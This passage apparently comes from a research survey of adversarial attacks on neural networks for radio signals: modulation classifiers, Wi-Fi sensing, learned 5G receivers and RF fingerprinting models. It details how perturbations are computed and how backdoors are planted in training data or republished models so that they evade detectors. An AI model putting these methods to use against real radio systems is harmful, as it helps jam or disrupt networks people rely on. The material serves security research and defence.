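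They also removed two of the attacker's other advantages. They made the attack black-box by computing the pattern on a substitute network with a different design, and they shifted the pattern by a random number of samples so that the attacker didn't need to match the signal's timing. The pattern was still about as effective. The shifts were circular, so samples pushed off one end of the 128-sample block came back at the other. A jammer could produce the same effect by repeating the pattern continuously, because the classifier would then receive some circular shift of it whenever it started recording.

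Sadeghi and Larsson describe their attacker as a transmitter, but they added the perturbation to the stored samples. As Flowers and colleagues point out, the perturbation never passed through a channel of its own, and even the attacker who didn't know the target model's parameters had the entire training dataset. The halved accuracy therefore doesn't show how much power a real jammer would need.

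### Attacks inside the receiver

Flowers and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method with direct access to the classifier's input, using the same data and a slightly modified version of the same network. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB, the network did worse than random guessing, which would be right 9% of the time with 11 classes. Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger, or about six times as powerful, to lower accuracy as much. Even at 30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power, it lowered accuracy more than noise did.

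The perturbation was still large by the standards of image recognition. At 10 dB, each I and Q value changes by about 0.079, whereas a well-known attack on a photograph of a panda needed changes of only 0.007. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the photograph had at least 196,608 input values and the radio signal only 256, so Flowers and colleagues tested whether longer inputs make a classifier easier to attack.

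They trained three copies of the network on five modulations, with inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest input gave the highest accuracy. It lost this lead once the signal-to-perturbation ratio fell below 55 dB, where the perturbation has only about a 300,000th of the signal's power. Below 15 dB the order was reversed, and the shortest input gave the highest accuracy. This fits the way the attack works, since a longer input contains more small changes whose effects add up. An eavesdropper that records for longer to improve its accuracy also gives the attacker more samples to alter.

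A wrong label can still help an eavesdropper narrow down the ways to demodulate a signal. Flowers and colleagues tracked how the network labelled one signal of each of several modulations as they increased the perturbation. At 10 dB, the network mislabelled the BPSK signal, but the wrong label was still a modulation whose symbols are points on the I/Q plane, not frequency-shift keying or an analogue broadcast.

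Stronger perturbations were not always more effective either. The network mislabelled the QAM16 signal at ratios below 30 dB, and the BPSK signal only below about 15 dB. But under the strongest perturbations it again classified the QAM16 signal as a form of QAM, with QAM64 scoring only slightly higher than the correct answer. With one signal per modulation, these results show what can happen, but not how often.

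### Physical limits on attacks against Wi-Fi sensing

A Wi-Fi receiver constantly estimates how the channel changes the strength and phase of the signal in each narrow frequency band it uses. People moving through a room alter these estimates, so a neural network can use them to recognise an activity such as walking, or to identify a person. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, attacked five network designs for these tasks, using two datasets from a laboratory and two from homes and offices with consumer devices. They altered the channel estimates after the receiver had extracted them and before the network processed them.

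An ordinary gradient attack can change the signal at one frequency and instant without changing it at neighbouring ones. Real radio channels rarely behave this way, because nearby frequencies fade together, people move slowly compared with the measurement rate, and neighbouring antennas receive related signals. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes therefore repeated each attack with limits that smoothed the perturbation across frequency and time and matched it to the relationship between the antennas. The table shows how often the attacks on activity recognition succeeded, averaged over the five designs.

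| Attack on activity recognition | Laboratory data, no physical limits | Laboratory data, with limits | Home and office data, no physical limits | Home and office data, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the network and the signal | 53.5% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Attacker uses a different network as a substitute | 8.8% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 59.1% | 30.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |

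The figures for the universal perturbation come from a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB. The others are averages over ratios of 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB, so the rows are not directly comparable. Within each row, the physical limits cut the success rate by about half or more. They also made the attacks slower to compute. For one network, the time per signal rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds while the success rate fell from 98% to 30%. Even with the limits, attacks on another network succeeded 51% of the time.

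Perturbations computed on a substitute network succeeded far less often here than in Sadeghi and Larsson's experiment. Even at 5 dB, they succeeded only 14.5% of the time on the laboratory data and 22.1% on the home and office data. The two experiments differ in task, networks and type of perturbation, but a black-box attack that works on one small modulation classifier does not necessarily work as well elsewhere.

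Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that simple designs resist attack better than complex ones. The simplest design was the hardest to fool, with an average attack success rate of 4.2% on the laboratory activity data, but it also had the most parameters, between 11 and 96 million depending on the dataset. The most vulnerable design on the same data, at 60.6%, had between 1.5 and 8.1 million. The results therefore give no reason to prefer small networks. However, safety did not increase steadily with size, and the results suggest that the design matters more than the number of parameters.

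Identification seemed much safer than activity recognition, as attacks on it succeeded less than 10% of the time on average. Part of this difference comes from how the attacks were tested. Any wrong answer counted as a success in activity recognition, but in identification the attack had to make the network misidentify someone as a particular other person, which is harder.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe attacks on the digital data as an upper bound on the disruption an attacker can cause. These attacks do assume the most access, but the search for a perturbation may still miss the most damaging one. On the home and office identification data, the average success rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4% when they added the physical limits. A perfect search could not produce this result, because every perturbation that respects the limits was also available without them. The search could also fall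 short with the limits in place, so some of the drop in the table may reflect a harder search rather than a safer network. The limits also only model a radio channel mathematically, since nobody transmitted these perturbations.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The attacks described so far are all evasion attacks. To plant a backdoor, an attacker instead adds a trigger to some of the training signals and changes their labels to a target label. During training, the network learns to associate the trigger with that label.

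Researchers judge a backdoor by the network's accuracy on clean signals, which don't contain the trigger, and by its attack success, the share of signals with the trigger that the network gives the target label. If accuracy on clean signals drops noticeably, the owner may become suspicious. A dangerous backdoor has high attack success and hardly changes this accuracy, so ordinary testing won't reveal it.

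In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) used a small phase rotation as the trigger. They trained a network on the older RadioML data to distinguish 8PSK from QAM16, after rotating some QAM16 signals and labelling them 8PSK. With 100 altered signals, or 10% of the total, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every SNR. Even with 400 altered signals, accuracy on clean signals stayed close to that of a network trained on clean data.

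A phase rotation is a convenient backdoor trigger in stored signals but may be unreliable over a radio link, where the channel and the receiver's oscillator also rotate the signal. These rotations could activate the backdoor by accident or hide the trigger. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried random rotations of the training signals as a defence. At an SNR of 10 dB, this lowered accuracy on clean signals from 80% to 52%, which suggests that their network relied on stable phases in the stored data.

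Clean and altered signals formed separate groups in the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which made the backdoor detectable. A second program, trained on these outputs, distinguished the two groups with more than 98% accuracy when 80 signals had been altered. However, training it required examples already known to be clean or altered, which the owner of a poisoned dataset would not have. A statistical test for outliers could not reliably find the backdoor when only a few signals had been altered.

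An attacker may tamper with training data during collection, or with a widely used public dataset. Attackers can also tamper with pre-trained models. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who downloads a clean model for recognising transmitters, retrains it with a backdoor and republishes it as an improved version. The attacker never sees the victim's data or labels. The retraining ties each of several short noise patterns to a fixed internal output, and any classifier that a victim builds on the model inherits this behaviour. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the attack on models for Wi-Fi and for LoRa, a long-range protocol for small devices. Khan and colleagues warn that, with the move towards large shared models, poisoned training data could affect every application built on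 the same model.

### Backdoors described as physical

In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) wanted to avoid editing the dataset's samples, which a well-protected organisation might notice. They used the distortion of a power amplifier, the last stage of a transmitter, as the trigger. An amplifier clips anything above its maximum output. The attack has four steps.

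1. In some of the training signals, the attacker raises samples that are just below the amplifier's limit, so the amplifier clips them.
2. The attacker changes the labels of these samples to the target label.
3. The owner trains the classifier on a mixture of clean and altered signals.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker predicts the distortion with a second neural network that imitates the amplifier, and sends it at the same time as a legitimate signal.

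All of this was simulated. The amplifier was a formula that caps the signal's amplitude, and the radio channel was a mathematical model. In the last step, Salmi and Bogucka added the predicted distortion directly to the test signals, without a separate channel from the attacker to the receiver. They justify this by citing Davaslioglu and Sagduyu for the claim that fading does not affect triggers. "Physical" therefore refers to the trigger's origin in the hardware, and the study does not show that the trigger would survive transmission. The attacker also still has to change the labels, which a transmitter that supplies training signals and reports its own modulation could do. An outsider would need access to the dataset.

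In simulation at an SNR of 8 dB, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time when 5% of the training signals were altered. With the phase-rotation trigger, 12% of the signals had to be altered for the same result. With 5% altered, attack success stayed above 92% at SNRs from −8 to 10 dB, and accuracy on clean signals stayed within about two percentage points of that of a network trained on unaltered signals.

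In a second study, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) used an explainability tool, SHAP, to decide where to put the trigger. SHAP estimates which parts of a signal most influence the network's answer by replacing different parts with pieces of other signals and recording how the network's score for the target label changes. The attacker then adds the trigger to the most influential stretch. The trigger is a short waveform based on typical signals of the target type, at least 15 dB weaker than the signal around it. It is designed to be added before transmission, but this study was also a simulation.

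Attack success rose from 68.7% at an SNR of −16 dB to 80.3% at 16 dB. Over the same range, the success rate of an older attack, which alters random positions, rose from 22.7% to 73.6%. Another attack, which adds a fixed pair of random patterns to I and Q, reached 80.5% at 16 dB, so choosing the position carefully helped mainly in heavy noise. Each attack altered about 4% of the samples within a signal, whereas the 5% in the amplifier study is the share of training signals that the attacker altered.

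Many of the successes at an SNR of −16 dB may be signals that the network would have given the target label even without the trigger. At this level the noise is 40 times as strong as the signal, so the trigger is at least 31 dB weaker than the noise. Even if a detector knew the trigger exactly and combined all 64 samples of the longest stretch that Salmi and Bogucka considered, the trigger would still be about 13 dB below the noise. Neither study reports how often signals without a trigger receive the target label, so this explanation cannot be ruled out. The results at higher SNRs are more informative.

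Salmi and Bogucka tested both triggers against three ways of detecting backdoors.

| Detection method | How it works | Amplifier trigger | Trigger placed with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for the smallest pattern that gives every signal a certain label; a score above 2 is suspicious | Scores of 0.92 to 1.13 | Scores of 0.92 to 1.13 |
| STRIP | Disturbs a signal in various ways and checks whether its label stays suspiciously constant | Confidence below 54% | Confidence of 54% |
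| Activation clustering | Looks for separate groups in the outputs of the last hidden layer | Separation score of 0.07, where detection requires 0.4 | 8.15% detected |

All three methods failed against both triggers, though they all caught the attack with the fixed pair of random patterns, which activation clustering detected 72.2% of the time. Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed pattern added to the signal, and Salmi and Bogucka argue that clipping does not produce one, because the distortion depends on the signal. The results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP are almost identical in the two studies, although the triggers and the simulated signals differ. Salmi and Bogucka do not comment on this, so the results for the second trigger deserve an independent check.

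### When an attacker can edit stored signals

An attacker who only has a radio cannot edit the data directly, as Adesina and colleagues stress, but someone inside the network might be able to. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, point to Open-RAN, an approach that combines radio equipment from different vendors in one mobile network. They expect neural networks in such systems to require large data transfers between the parts, including transfers of I/Q samples. An attacker with access to a connection or a storage device could change the samples after the receiver has corrected them for channel effects. The attacker might also know the network's parameters, since more and more models are publicly available. Experiments on stored signals represent this situation well.

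Experiments on stored signals provide much less evidence about an attacker who has to transmit the perturbation. An attack that fails even when the attacker controls every sample is unlikely to work by radio, but one that succeeds on a stored signal may still fail by radio. Flowers and colleagues showed that a little random noise can undo a perturbation. They added noise to a BPSK signal that the network had mislabelled at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB, running 1,000 trials at each noise level. At an SNR of 17 dB, the network gave the correct label in at least a quarter of the trials. When the noise had about half the power of the perturbation, the correct label scored higher than the wrong one on average. However, a QPSK example became more sensitive to noise but kept its wrong label, and the 8PSK and QAM16 examples showed no such effect.

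## Simulated radio links: attacks on classifiers and learned receivers

Unlike someone who edits stored samples, a jammer has to send its perturbation through a radio channel of its own. Simulated links reproduce this step in software. Kim and colleagues simulated such an attack on VT-CNN2, the small classifier from the stored-signal experiments, using the older RadioML data at an SNR of 10 dB. In their model, each received sample is

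r_j = h_j x_j + a_j δ_j + n_j

Here x_j is the transmitted signal, δ_j the perturbation and n_j the noise. The complex numbers h_j and a_j describe the channels from the transmitter and from the attacker; multiplying by them scales a sample and rotates its phase. The attacker's channel included path loss typical of a city, shadowing (random loss from buildings and other obstacles) and Rayleigh fading, the strong fluctuation that occurs when many reflections arrive and no direct path dominates.

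Kim and colleagues first tried the attack that Sadeghi and Larsson had designed for stored signals, which in effect assumes that every a_j equals 1. At low power, it barely reduced accuracy. Perturbations designed for the actual channel reduced it significantly. The same group had reported this result in an earlier conference paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), which was also a simulation study despite its title.

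### Why the channel undoes a perturbation

A perturbation works because many small changes all push the loss in the same direction. Let g_j be the gradient at sample j, written as a complex number. To a first approximation, the perturbation raises the loss by

Σ |g_j| · |a_j δ_j| · cos φ_j

where φ_j is the angle between the arriving perturbation and g_j. When the attacker edits a stored file, it can make every φ_j zero. If the channel rotates each sample by a random angle, about half of the cosines become negative and the contributions largely cancel, as they do for random noise. If the channel rotates the whole block by the same angle, the effect shrinks by the cosine of that angle. A quarter turn removes it, and a half turn makes the classifier more confident of the correct label. At 3.5 GHz, the wavelength is 8.6 cm, so a path just 2 cm longer than expected causes a quarter turn.

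An attacker who knows a_j can correct for it by multiplying each sample of the perturbation by the complex conjugate of a_j. This cancels the channel's rotation and puts more power where the channel is strong. For a fixed transmit power, it gives the largest possible value of the sum above. Dividing by a_j instead would make the intended pattern arrive undistorted, but it uses most of the power on the samples for which the channel is weakest, so the whole pattern has to shrink to stay within the power limit.

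In the simulations, the second method clearly beat the first. Both correct the rotation, so the difference comes from the power that reaches the receiver. The original attack therefore probably failed both because the channel rotated the perturbation and because it weakened the perturbation after it left the attacker's antenna, where the power limit applied.

At most power levels, the strongest attack aimed for any wrong label rather than a particular one. With 11 modulations, a targeted attack has only ten directions to choose from, while an untargeted one can move the signal in any direction that gets it misclassified.

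### What the attacker loses with each missing piece of knowledge

These attacks assume that the attacker knows the channel, the exact signal and the network's parameters. Kim and colleagues removed these assumptions step by step.

An attacker who knows only the channel's statistics can simulate many possible channels, compute a perturbation for each and use the direction these perturbations have most in common. An attacker who knows the channel but not the signal can do the same with signals collected earlier. The second attacker did better, so knowing the channel helped more than knowing the signal. Its universal perturbation, based on only 40 collected signals, even outperformed the attack that divides by a_j, which requires both the exact channel and the exact signal.

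Next, they assumed the attacker did not know the network's parameters. With a substitute network of the same design, trained on different data, the universal perturbation did about as well as the attacks based on channel statistics. With a substitute that had one extra layer of 256 units, at high power it did only about as well as the original attack that ignores the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson found a much smaller loss on stored signals, where a substitute with a different design hardly weakened the attack.

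All of these attackers still have one advantage, because the simulation aligns the perturbation with the signal in time.

### Several receivers and several antennas

One transmission can reach many receivers, each through a different channel. Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers and found that a perturbation designed for the first had no effect on the second. To fool both, the attacker has to add the gradients of the two classifiers, each corrected for its own channel, and compute one perturbation from the sum. This worked better than computing two separate perturbations and combining them, but it requires knowing both channels, which limits how much broadcasting helps an attacker.

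Extra antennas can make an attack stronger without extra power, as Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*. Splitting the power among several separate attackers, each with one antenna, didn't lower accuracy any further. For a single attacker with two antennas, the result depended on how it divided its power:

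- Giving more power to the antenna with the weaker channel was worse than having only one antenna.
- Giving more power to the antenna with the stronger channel was about as good as having one antenna.
- Using only the better antenna for each block was slightly better than having one antenna.
- Switching to the better antenna for every sample was much better than any of these.

Gaussian noise did little damage even with the last method, so the gain depends on the perturbation as well as the power. More antennas lowered accuracy further, mainly when the total power was low.

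The large gain from switching depends on how quickly the simulated channel varies. Each of the 128 samples in a block has its own fading value, so one antenna may be better for one sample and the other for the next. Real channels usually change more slowly. At a million samples per second, a block lasts 0.13 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h moves less than 4 mm in that time. Its channel would hardly change, so switching for every sample would amount to choosing one antenna for the whole block.

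### Misaligned and intermittent attacks

In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) studied the timing that Kim and colleagues took for granted. They attacked VT-CNN2 and four networks that identify a signal's protocol as Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G, which would be useful in bands that these systems share. Software generated the protocol signals, and each input contained 512 I/Q samples at an SNR of 15 dB. The channels added noise but no fading, so in that respect the tests were easier for the attacker than those of Kim and colleagues.

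Three of the protocol classifiers were recurrent networks, which process the samples in sequence. They reached about 91% accuracy without an attack. The fourth, a convolutional network like VT-CNN2, reached 97% without an attack but did worst under strong perturbations.

At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of roughly 12 dB, the fast gradient sign method lowered accuracy on the protocol signals to 12.8% when the attacker had the network itself, compared with 33% for random guessing among three protocols. Accuracy was 19.7% when the attacker had a network of the same design trained from different random starting values, and 48.4% when the substitute was of a different type, recurrent instead of convolutional or the reverse. The attacker's training data mattered less for the convolutional network, where a substitute trained on signals received through a different channel did almost as much damage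 as one that differed only in its random starting values.

DeepFool, an iterative attack that stops as soon as the label changes, was stronger than the fast gradient sign method when the attacker had access to the target network, lowering accuracy to 8.1%. It was weaker with most substitute networks, although it used more power. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two labels, and that boundary is in a slightly different place in a substitute network.

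On the protocol signals, misaligning the perturbation by one sample greatly weakened the attack, and the damage kept decreasing until the shift reached about 100 samples. Even then, the perturbation lowered accuracy more than Gaussian noise of the same power. On the modulation data, the effect levelled off after about ten samples. At a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 16 dB, a perturbation shifted by more than ten samples lowered accuracy no more than noise did. The universal pattern of Sadeghi and Larsson still worked despite such shifts because its design didn't depend on one particular signal. An attacker who uses it therefore doesn't need the precise timing that a perturbation made for one signal requires.

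An attacker may also transmit intermittently to avoid detection. On the protocol signals, the attack remained effective when fewer than 50 of the perturbation's 512 samples were missing, and with 300 missing it still did more damage than noise. On the modulation data, the effect declined almost in proportion to the number of missing samples. Zhang and colleagues assumed perfect timing whenever the attacker was transmitting, so they did not test an attack that was both intermittent and misaligned.

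Noise as strong as the signal lowered accuracy on the protocol signals to around 70%. Adding a perturbation 5 dB weaker than the signal lowered it further, to about 20%.

### Adversarial training in two steps

Adversarial training usually prepares a network for perturbations of one strength. Zhang and colleagues found that training VT-CNN2 on strong perturbations helped it against attacks of similar strength, but could make it do worse against much weaker attacks than it did without adversarial training. They therefore split the defence into two steps.

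1. A recurrent network estimates how strong the perturbation is, choosing between none and three strengths.
2. The system passes the signal to one of four classifiers, each trained for one of these cases.

The first network chose the correct level 72% of the time and was within one level 96.75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that the complete system raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, from about 10% to about 60% at high SNRs against the strongest perturbation. Without an attack, the system's accuracy was about 76%, slightly below that of the original network.

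The strongest perturbation in this test was only about 2 dB weaker than the signal, judging by how Zhang and colleagues relate the attack's step size to its power. They treat a perturbation as hidden only if it is more than 10 dB weaker, so the largest gain applies to an attack that a receiver could probably notice in other ways. For the weakest perturbation, about 16 dB weaker than the signal, the system still reached more than 60%, compared with 50% for a network that cleans the signal before classification and nearly 50% for a vote among six classifiers.

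The defence also depends on guessing the type of attack. After training on the fast gradient sign method, it raised accuracy against DeepFool by only 8%. After training on DeepFool, it reached 57% accuracy at high SNRs. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who steals the original network before the defender retrains it. An attacker who could also copy the retrained classifiers and the network that chooses between them might do more damage, but the paper reports no test of this.

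### End-to-end learned links

An attack on a learned receiver can destroy the message itself, while an attack on a classifier only changes how a signal is labeled. The simplest target is a link in which neural networks replace both the transmitter and the receiver. Engineers train the two networks together as an autoencoder. The first network turns a message into a signal, and the second recovers the message from the received signal. The usual measure of damage is the block error rate, the share of messages or coded blocks that the receiver gets wrong.

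Sadeghi and Larsson attacked a simulated radio link in 2019 and found that a perturbation could do more damage than conventional jamming. Bahramali and colleagues (2021) then used a generator, a neural network that produces perturbations without seeing the signal, in both white-box and black-box attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack …*. They trained their generator both to make the receiver choose the wrong message and to prevent a second network, the discriminator, from distinguishing the perturbed signal from a clean received one.

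Chen and colleagues tested a tiny link that sent four bits as seven numbers and used two networks, with 133 and 400 parameters. The SNR was 8 dB and the perturbation was as strong as the noise, so the signal-to-perturbation ratio was also 8 dB. The table shows the reported increase in the block error rate for their generator and three earlier attacks.

| Attack | Noise only | Rayleigh fading | High-speed railway |
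|---|---|---|---|
| New generator | +119.7% | +80.3% | +79.9% |
| Sadeghi and Larsson's attack from 2019 | +65.5% | +57.8% | +45.6% |
| Attack based on the Carlini–Wagner method from image recognition | +72.7% | +47.4% | +9.2% |
| Universal perturbation from image recognition | +49.4% | +25.8% | +29.1% |

Gaussian noise of the same power did the least damage on all three channels. The ranking is clear, but the percentages are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues also report that the perturbation changed the block error rate by 22 dB at this SNR. That is a factor of more than 100, whereas an increase of 119.7% is a factor of only 2.2. The percentages may be relative to plain jamming, since even doubling the noise on a good link multiplies its error rate many times.

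They also compared the learned link with a conventional one that used BPSK and a standard error-correcting code, the (7,4) Hamming code. Without an attack, the learned link made fewer errors. They didn't attack the conventional link, so the study can't show whether a learned link is easier to jam than a conventional one.

Chen and colleagues wanted an attack that needs no information about its target. Once trained, their generator needs no such information, but its training uses the original messages and the receiver's output. They acknowledge this and argue that it limits the method to authorised testing. The fading in the table affects only the legitimate signal. The perturbation is applied directly to the receiver's input, so these results don't include the channel effects that defeated the original attack in the simulations by Kim and colleagues.

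*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included the attacker's channel in a simulation of four receivers and four attackers. Each attacker has 16 antennas and aims a beam at one receiver. Some energy from each beam leaks to the other receivers, and the combined leakage could reveal the attack. A neural network therefore sets the attackers' transmit powers based on the receivers' positions. A generator then computes the perturbation from the current channel and the beam's direction. This combination caused decoding errors more often than five other attacks, and its success varied less as the channels changed.

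The paper's subtitle calls these attacks undetectable, but the evidence for this is weak. Jiang and colleagues measured how far the attacked waveform was from the clean one, and their attack stayed the closest of the six. A real receiver doesn't have the clean waveform, so it can't make this comparison. Jiang and colleagues did not test the attack against an actual detector or compare it with plain noise. The results show that their attack changes the signal less than the other five for a given success rate, but not that a receiver would fail to detect it.

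The generator could also be too slow. It took 0.57 seconds on average to run, compared with 24 seconds to an hour for the three attacks that compute gradients. In the simulation, the channel changes in every time slot. If 0.57 seconds is the time needed for one perturbation, a channel that varies as fast as a real mobile link would change before the attacker could transmit.

### 5G receivers with error correction

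The links in these two studies send four bits at a time. Saini and colleagues attacked a simulated 5G uplink, which is closer to a working phone network. It used QPSK, blocks of 1,392 data bits and a receiver with two antennas. A neural network in the receiver estimated each bit, and a conventional decoder then corrected the errors using LDPC codes, the error-correcting codes that 5G uses for data. The researchers tested two neural networks, NeuralReceiver with 4.86 million parameters and a reduced version of DeepRx with 0.64 million.

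As mentioned in the discussion of proofs, standard gradient attacks did little more damage than random noise here, because of how the decoder combines its estimates. Each estimate is a number whose sign gives the more likely bit and whose size gives the confidence. The decoder passes these numbers through a function that is almost flat for confident estimates, so a small change to the input hardly changes the output. The gradient therefore shrinks by a factor of 10 to 100 in each of the first rounds of decoding, until the attacker has almost no gradient to follow.

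Saini and colleagues got around this in two ways. The first attack adds up the decoder's errors after every round, so the gradient from the early rounds still counts. The second ignores the decoder and attacks the estimates before they reach it, by maximising

L = (1/n) Σ max(0, m − s_j ℓ_j)

Here ℓ_j is the estimate for bit j, s_j is +1 or −1 depending on the true bit, and n is the number of coded bits. A bit counts only if the network gets it wrong, or gets it right with confidence below m, which is set to 2. Enough wrong or uncertain estimates will make the decoder fail, even though the attack is designed without regard to how the decoder works.

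Both attacks caused almost every block to fail, even at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 12 dB, when each perturbation was tested on the channel it was designed for. In this version, the attacker optimises the perturbation for the receiver's actual noise as well as its channel, which requires knowledge no attacker could have. The more informative test applied the same perturbations to channels the attacker had not seen.

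| Receiver | Attack | Block error rate at 12 dB | Block error rate at 4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | On every decoding round | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
| NeuralReceiver | On the estimates before decoding | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | On every decoding round | 0.000014 | 0.54 |
| DeepRx | On the estimates before decoding | 0.03 | 0.72 |

For the NeuralReceiver, the attack on the estimates made half of the blocks fail at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB. The attack on every round had the same effect at 5 dB, and Gaussian noise did at 1.5 dB. The attack on the estimates thus needed about a seventh of the power of Gaussian noise. Its perturbation was also weaker than the noise already on the link, where the SNR was about 5 dB. DeepRx withstood perturbations 1 to 3 dB stronger before half of its blocks failed.

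The attack on the estimates also works on new channels because it concentrates on the parts of the signal that contain pilots, which are known reference symbols in the same positions for every channel. The attack found these positions without any information about the signal's layout. Saini and colleagues showed that a carefully designed perturbation is much more effective than noise against two neural receivers. Conventional receivers also depend on pilots and might be vulnerable to a similar attack, but the study did not test any.

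Saini and colleagues also added the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas, with independent values for each antenna. A jammer with one antenna sends a single waveform, which reaches both receiving antennas through its own channels, so it can't produce every combination of values. They describe their result as a vulnerability of the receiver model, not as an attack someone could carry out over the air.

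### Which assumptions a real attacker could meet

An attacker could realistically obtain the network's parameters if the manufacturer uses a public model or the attacker can extract the model from a product. Otherwise, the attacker needs a substitute model, and results from Kim and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the substitute must closely resemble the target.

An outsider rarely knows the exact signal early enough, except for parts that are always the same, such as pilots. Timing the attack is also difficult, because a receiver for the 20 MHz channels that Zhang and colleagues simulated takes at least 20 million samples per second. One sample therefore lasts at most 50 nanoseconds, in which a radio wave travels 15 metres. The attacker would have to know the distances to that accuracy and also correct for delays in its own equipment. A universal perturbation avoids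 both problems but needs more power.

The exact channel to the target may be the hardest thing for an attacker to learn. If the target also transmits on the same frequency, the attacker can measure the channel from those transmissions, because the path is the same in both directions. If the target only receives, the attacker has no transmissions to measure but can still learn what channels are typical in the area, which is all that attacks based on channel statistics require.

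If the channel changes slowly, an attacker who does not know it may do better than the simulations by Kim and colleagues suggest. When the channel rotates a whole block by one unknown angle, a perturbation keeps at least half of its first-order effect if that angle is within 60 degrees of the one it was designed for, which happens a third of the time by chance. This could be enough for an attacker who only needs to disrupt some blocks, provided that enough power reaches the receiver.

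## Simulated radio links: hiding a transmission from an eavesdropper's classifier

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal doesn't have to guess the signal or its timing, as a jammer does, but the intended receiver still has to decode the result. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, treat this as a problem with three parties. The transmitter turns a message into a block of samples x and adds a perturbation δ. The receiver and the eavesdropper then pick up

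y₁ = α(x + δ) + z₁ and y₂ = α(x + δ) + z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are independent noise. The factor α keeps the total power at its original level. The receiver knows nothing about the perturbation and demodulates as usual. The transmitter, which can't know z₂ in advance, wants the eavesdropper's classifier to mislabel y₂ while the receiver still gets nearly all its bits right from y₁.

### Eight modulations at 20 dB

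Hameed and colleagues simulated links with noise but no fading. An error-correcting code added one redundant bit to every two data bits. The eavesdropper classified blocks of 128 I/Q samples, using a separate convolutional network for each SNR. The transmitter had a copy of the eavesdropper's network and computed its perturbation with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

Each block had an energy of 128. The perturbation had a norm of at most 3, so its energy was at most 9, about 7% of the block's. The signal-to-perturbation ratio was therefore at least 10 log₁₀(128/9) ≈ 11.5 dB. The table shows how often the eavesdropper recognised each modulation at an SNR of 20 dB.

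| Modulation | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| GFSK (frequency-shift keying) | 100% | 2% |
| CPFSK (frequency-shift keying) | 100% | 96.3% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7% |
| 8PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| PAM4 (four amplitude levels) | 100% | 9.6% |
| QAM16 | 48% | 37.6% |
| QAM64 | 52.6% | 37.6% |
| Mean | 87% | 33% |

Random noise of the same energy made little difference. The results varied widely around the mean, with 8PSK almost completely hidden from the classifier and CPFSK barely hidden at all. Plots of the perturbed signals suggest why some modulations were harder to hide. CPFSK kept its characteristic shape, and perturbed BPSK still looked unlike any of the other seven modulations. QAM16 and QAM64 left little room for improvement because the classifier's accuracy on them was already about 50%, the same as guessing between the two.

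The perturbation helped only at SNRs above about −5 dB. Below that, the noise already made the signal hard to classify. The eavesdropper's accuracy against perturbed signals rose until the SNR reached about 0 dB, then fell because less noise masked the perturbation. This method therefore works best against an eavesdropper with clear reception, whereas secrecy coding and the square root law both depend on the eavesdropper's noise.

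Hameed and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, with perturbations computed on a separately trained network of the same design. These worked about as well as the white-box perturbations at medium SNRs but less well at high SNRs, where the white-box perturbations were most effective. The approach also worked against a decision tree that used hand-designed features and was usually less accurate than the neural network.

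### What the intended receiver pays

At an SNR of 20 dB, this perturbation is seven times as strong as the noise. If it affects the receiver like random noise, it lowers the receiver's SNR to about 11 dB. More transmit power hardly helps, because the perturbation grows with the signal.

Whether the perturbation causes bit errors depends on the spacing of the constellation points. A QPSK point has to move by 0.71 times the signal's root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude before the receiver decodes it as a neighbouring point, while a QAM64 point has to move by only 0.15 times that amplitude. The perturbation's RMS amplitude is 0.27 times the signal's. The receiver's filter removes part of the perturbation, but QAM64 still had many bit errors at high SNRs, and QAM16 had somewhat fewer. In a test with perturbations of different strengths, BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK had no bit errors even at a norm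 of 6, which is only 5.5 dB below the signal.

Hameed and colleagues then included the BER in the calculation. The BER changes in jumps, as individual bits flip, so it has no usable gradient. They estimated one by making many small random changes to the signal and counting how the number of errors changed. One version of their method subtracts a weighted BER from the quantity it maximises. The other allows only steps that should leave the BER unchanged. At SNRs of 12 dB or more, both fooled the classifier about as well as the original perturbation and caused far fewer bit errors, although QAM64 still had many more than with no perturbation. The calculation handled 100 blocks together, so a real transmitter would have to delay the first block until it had the last.

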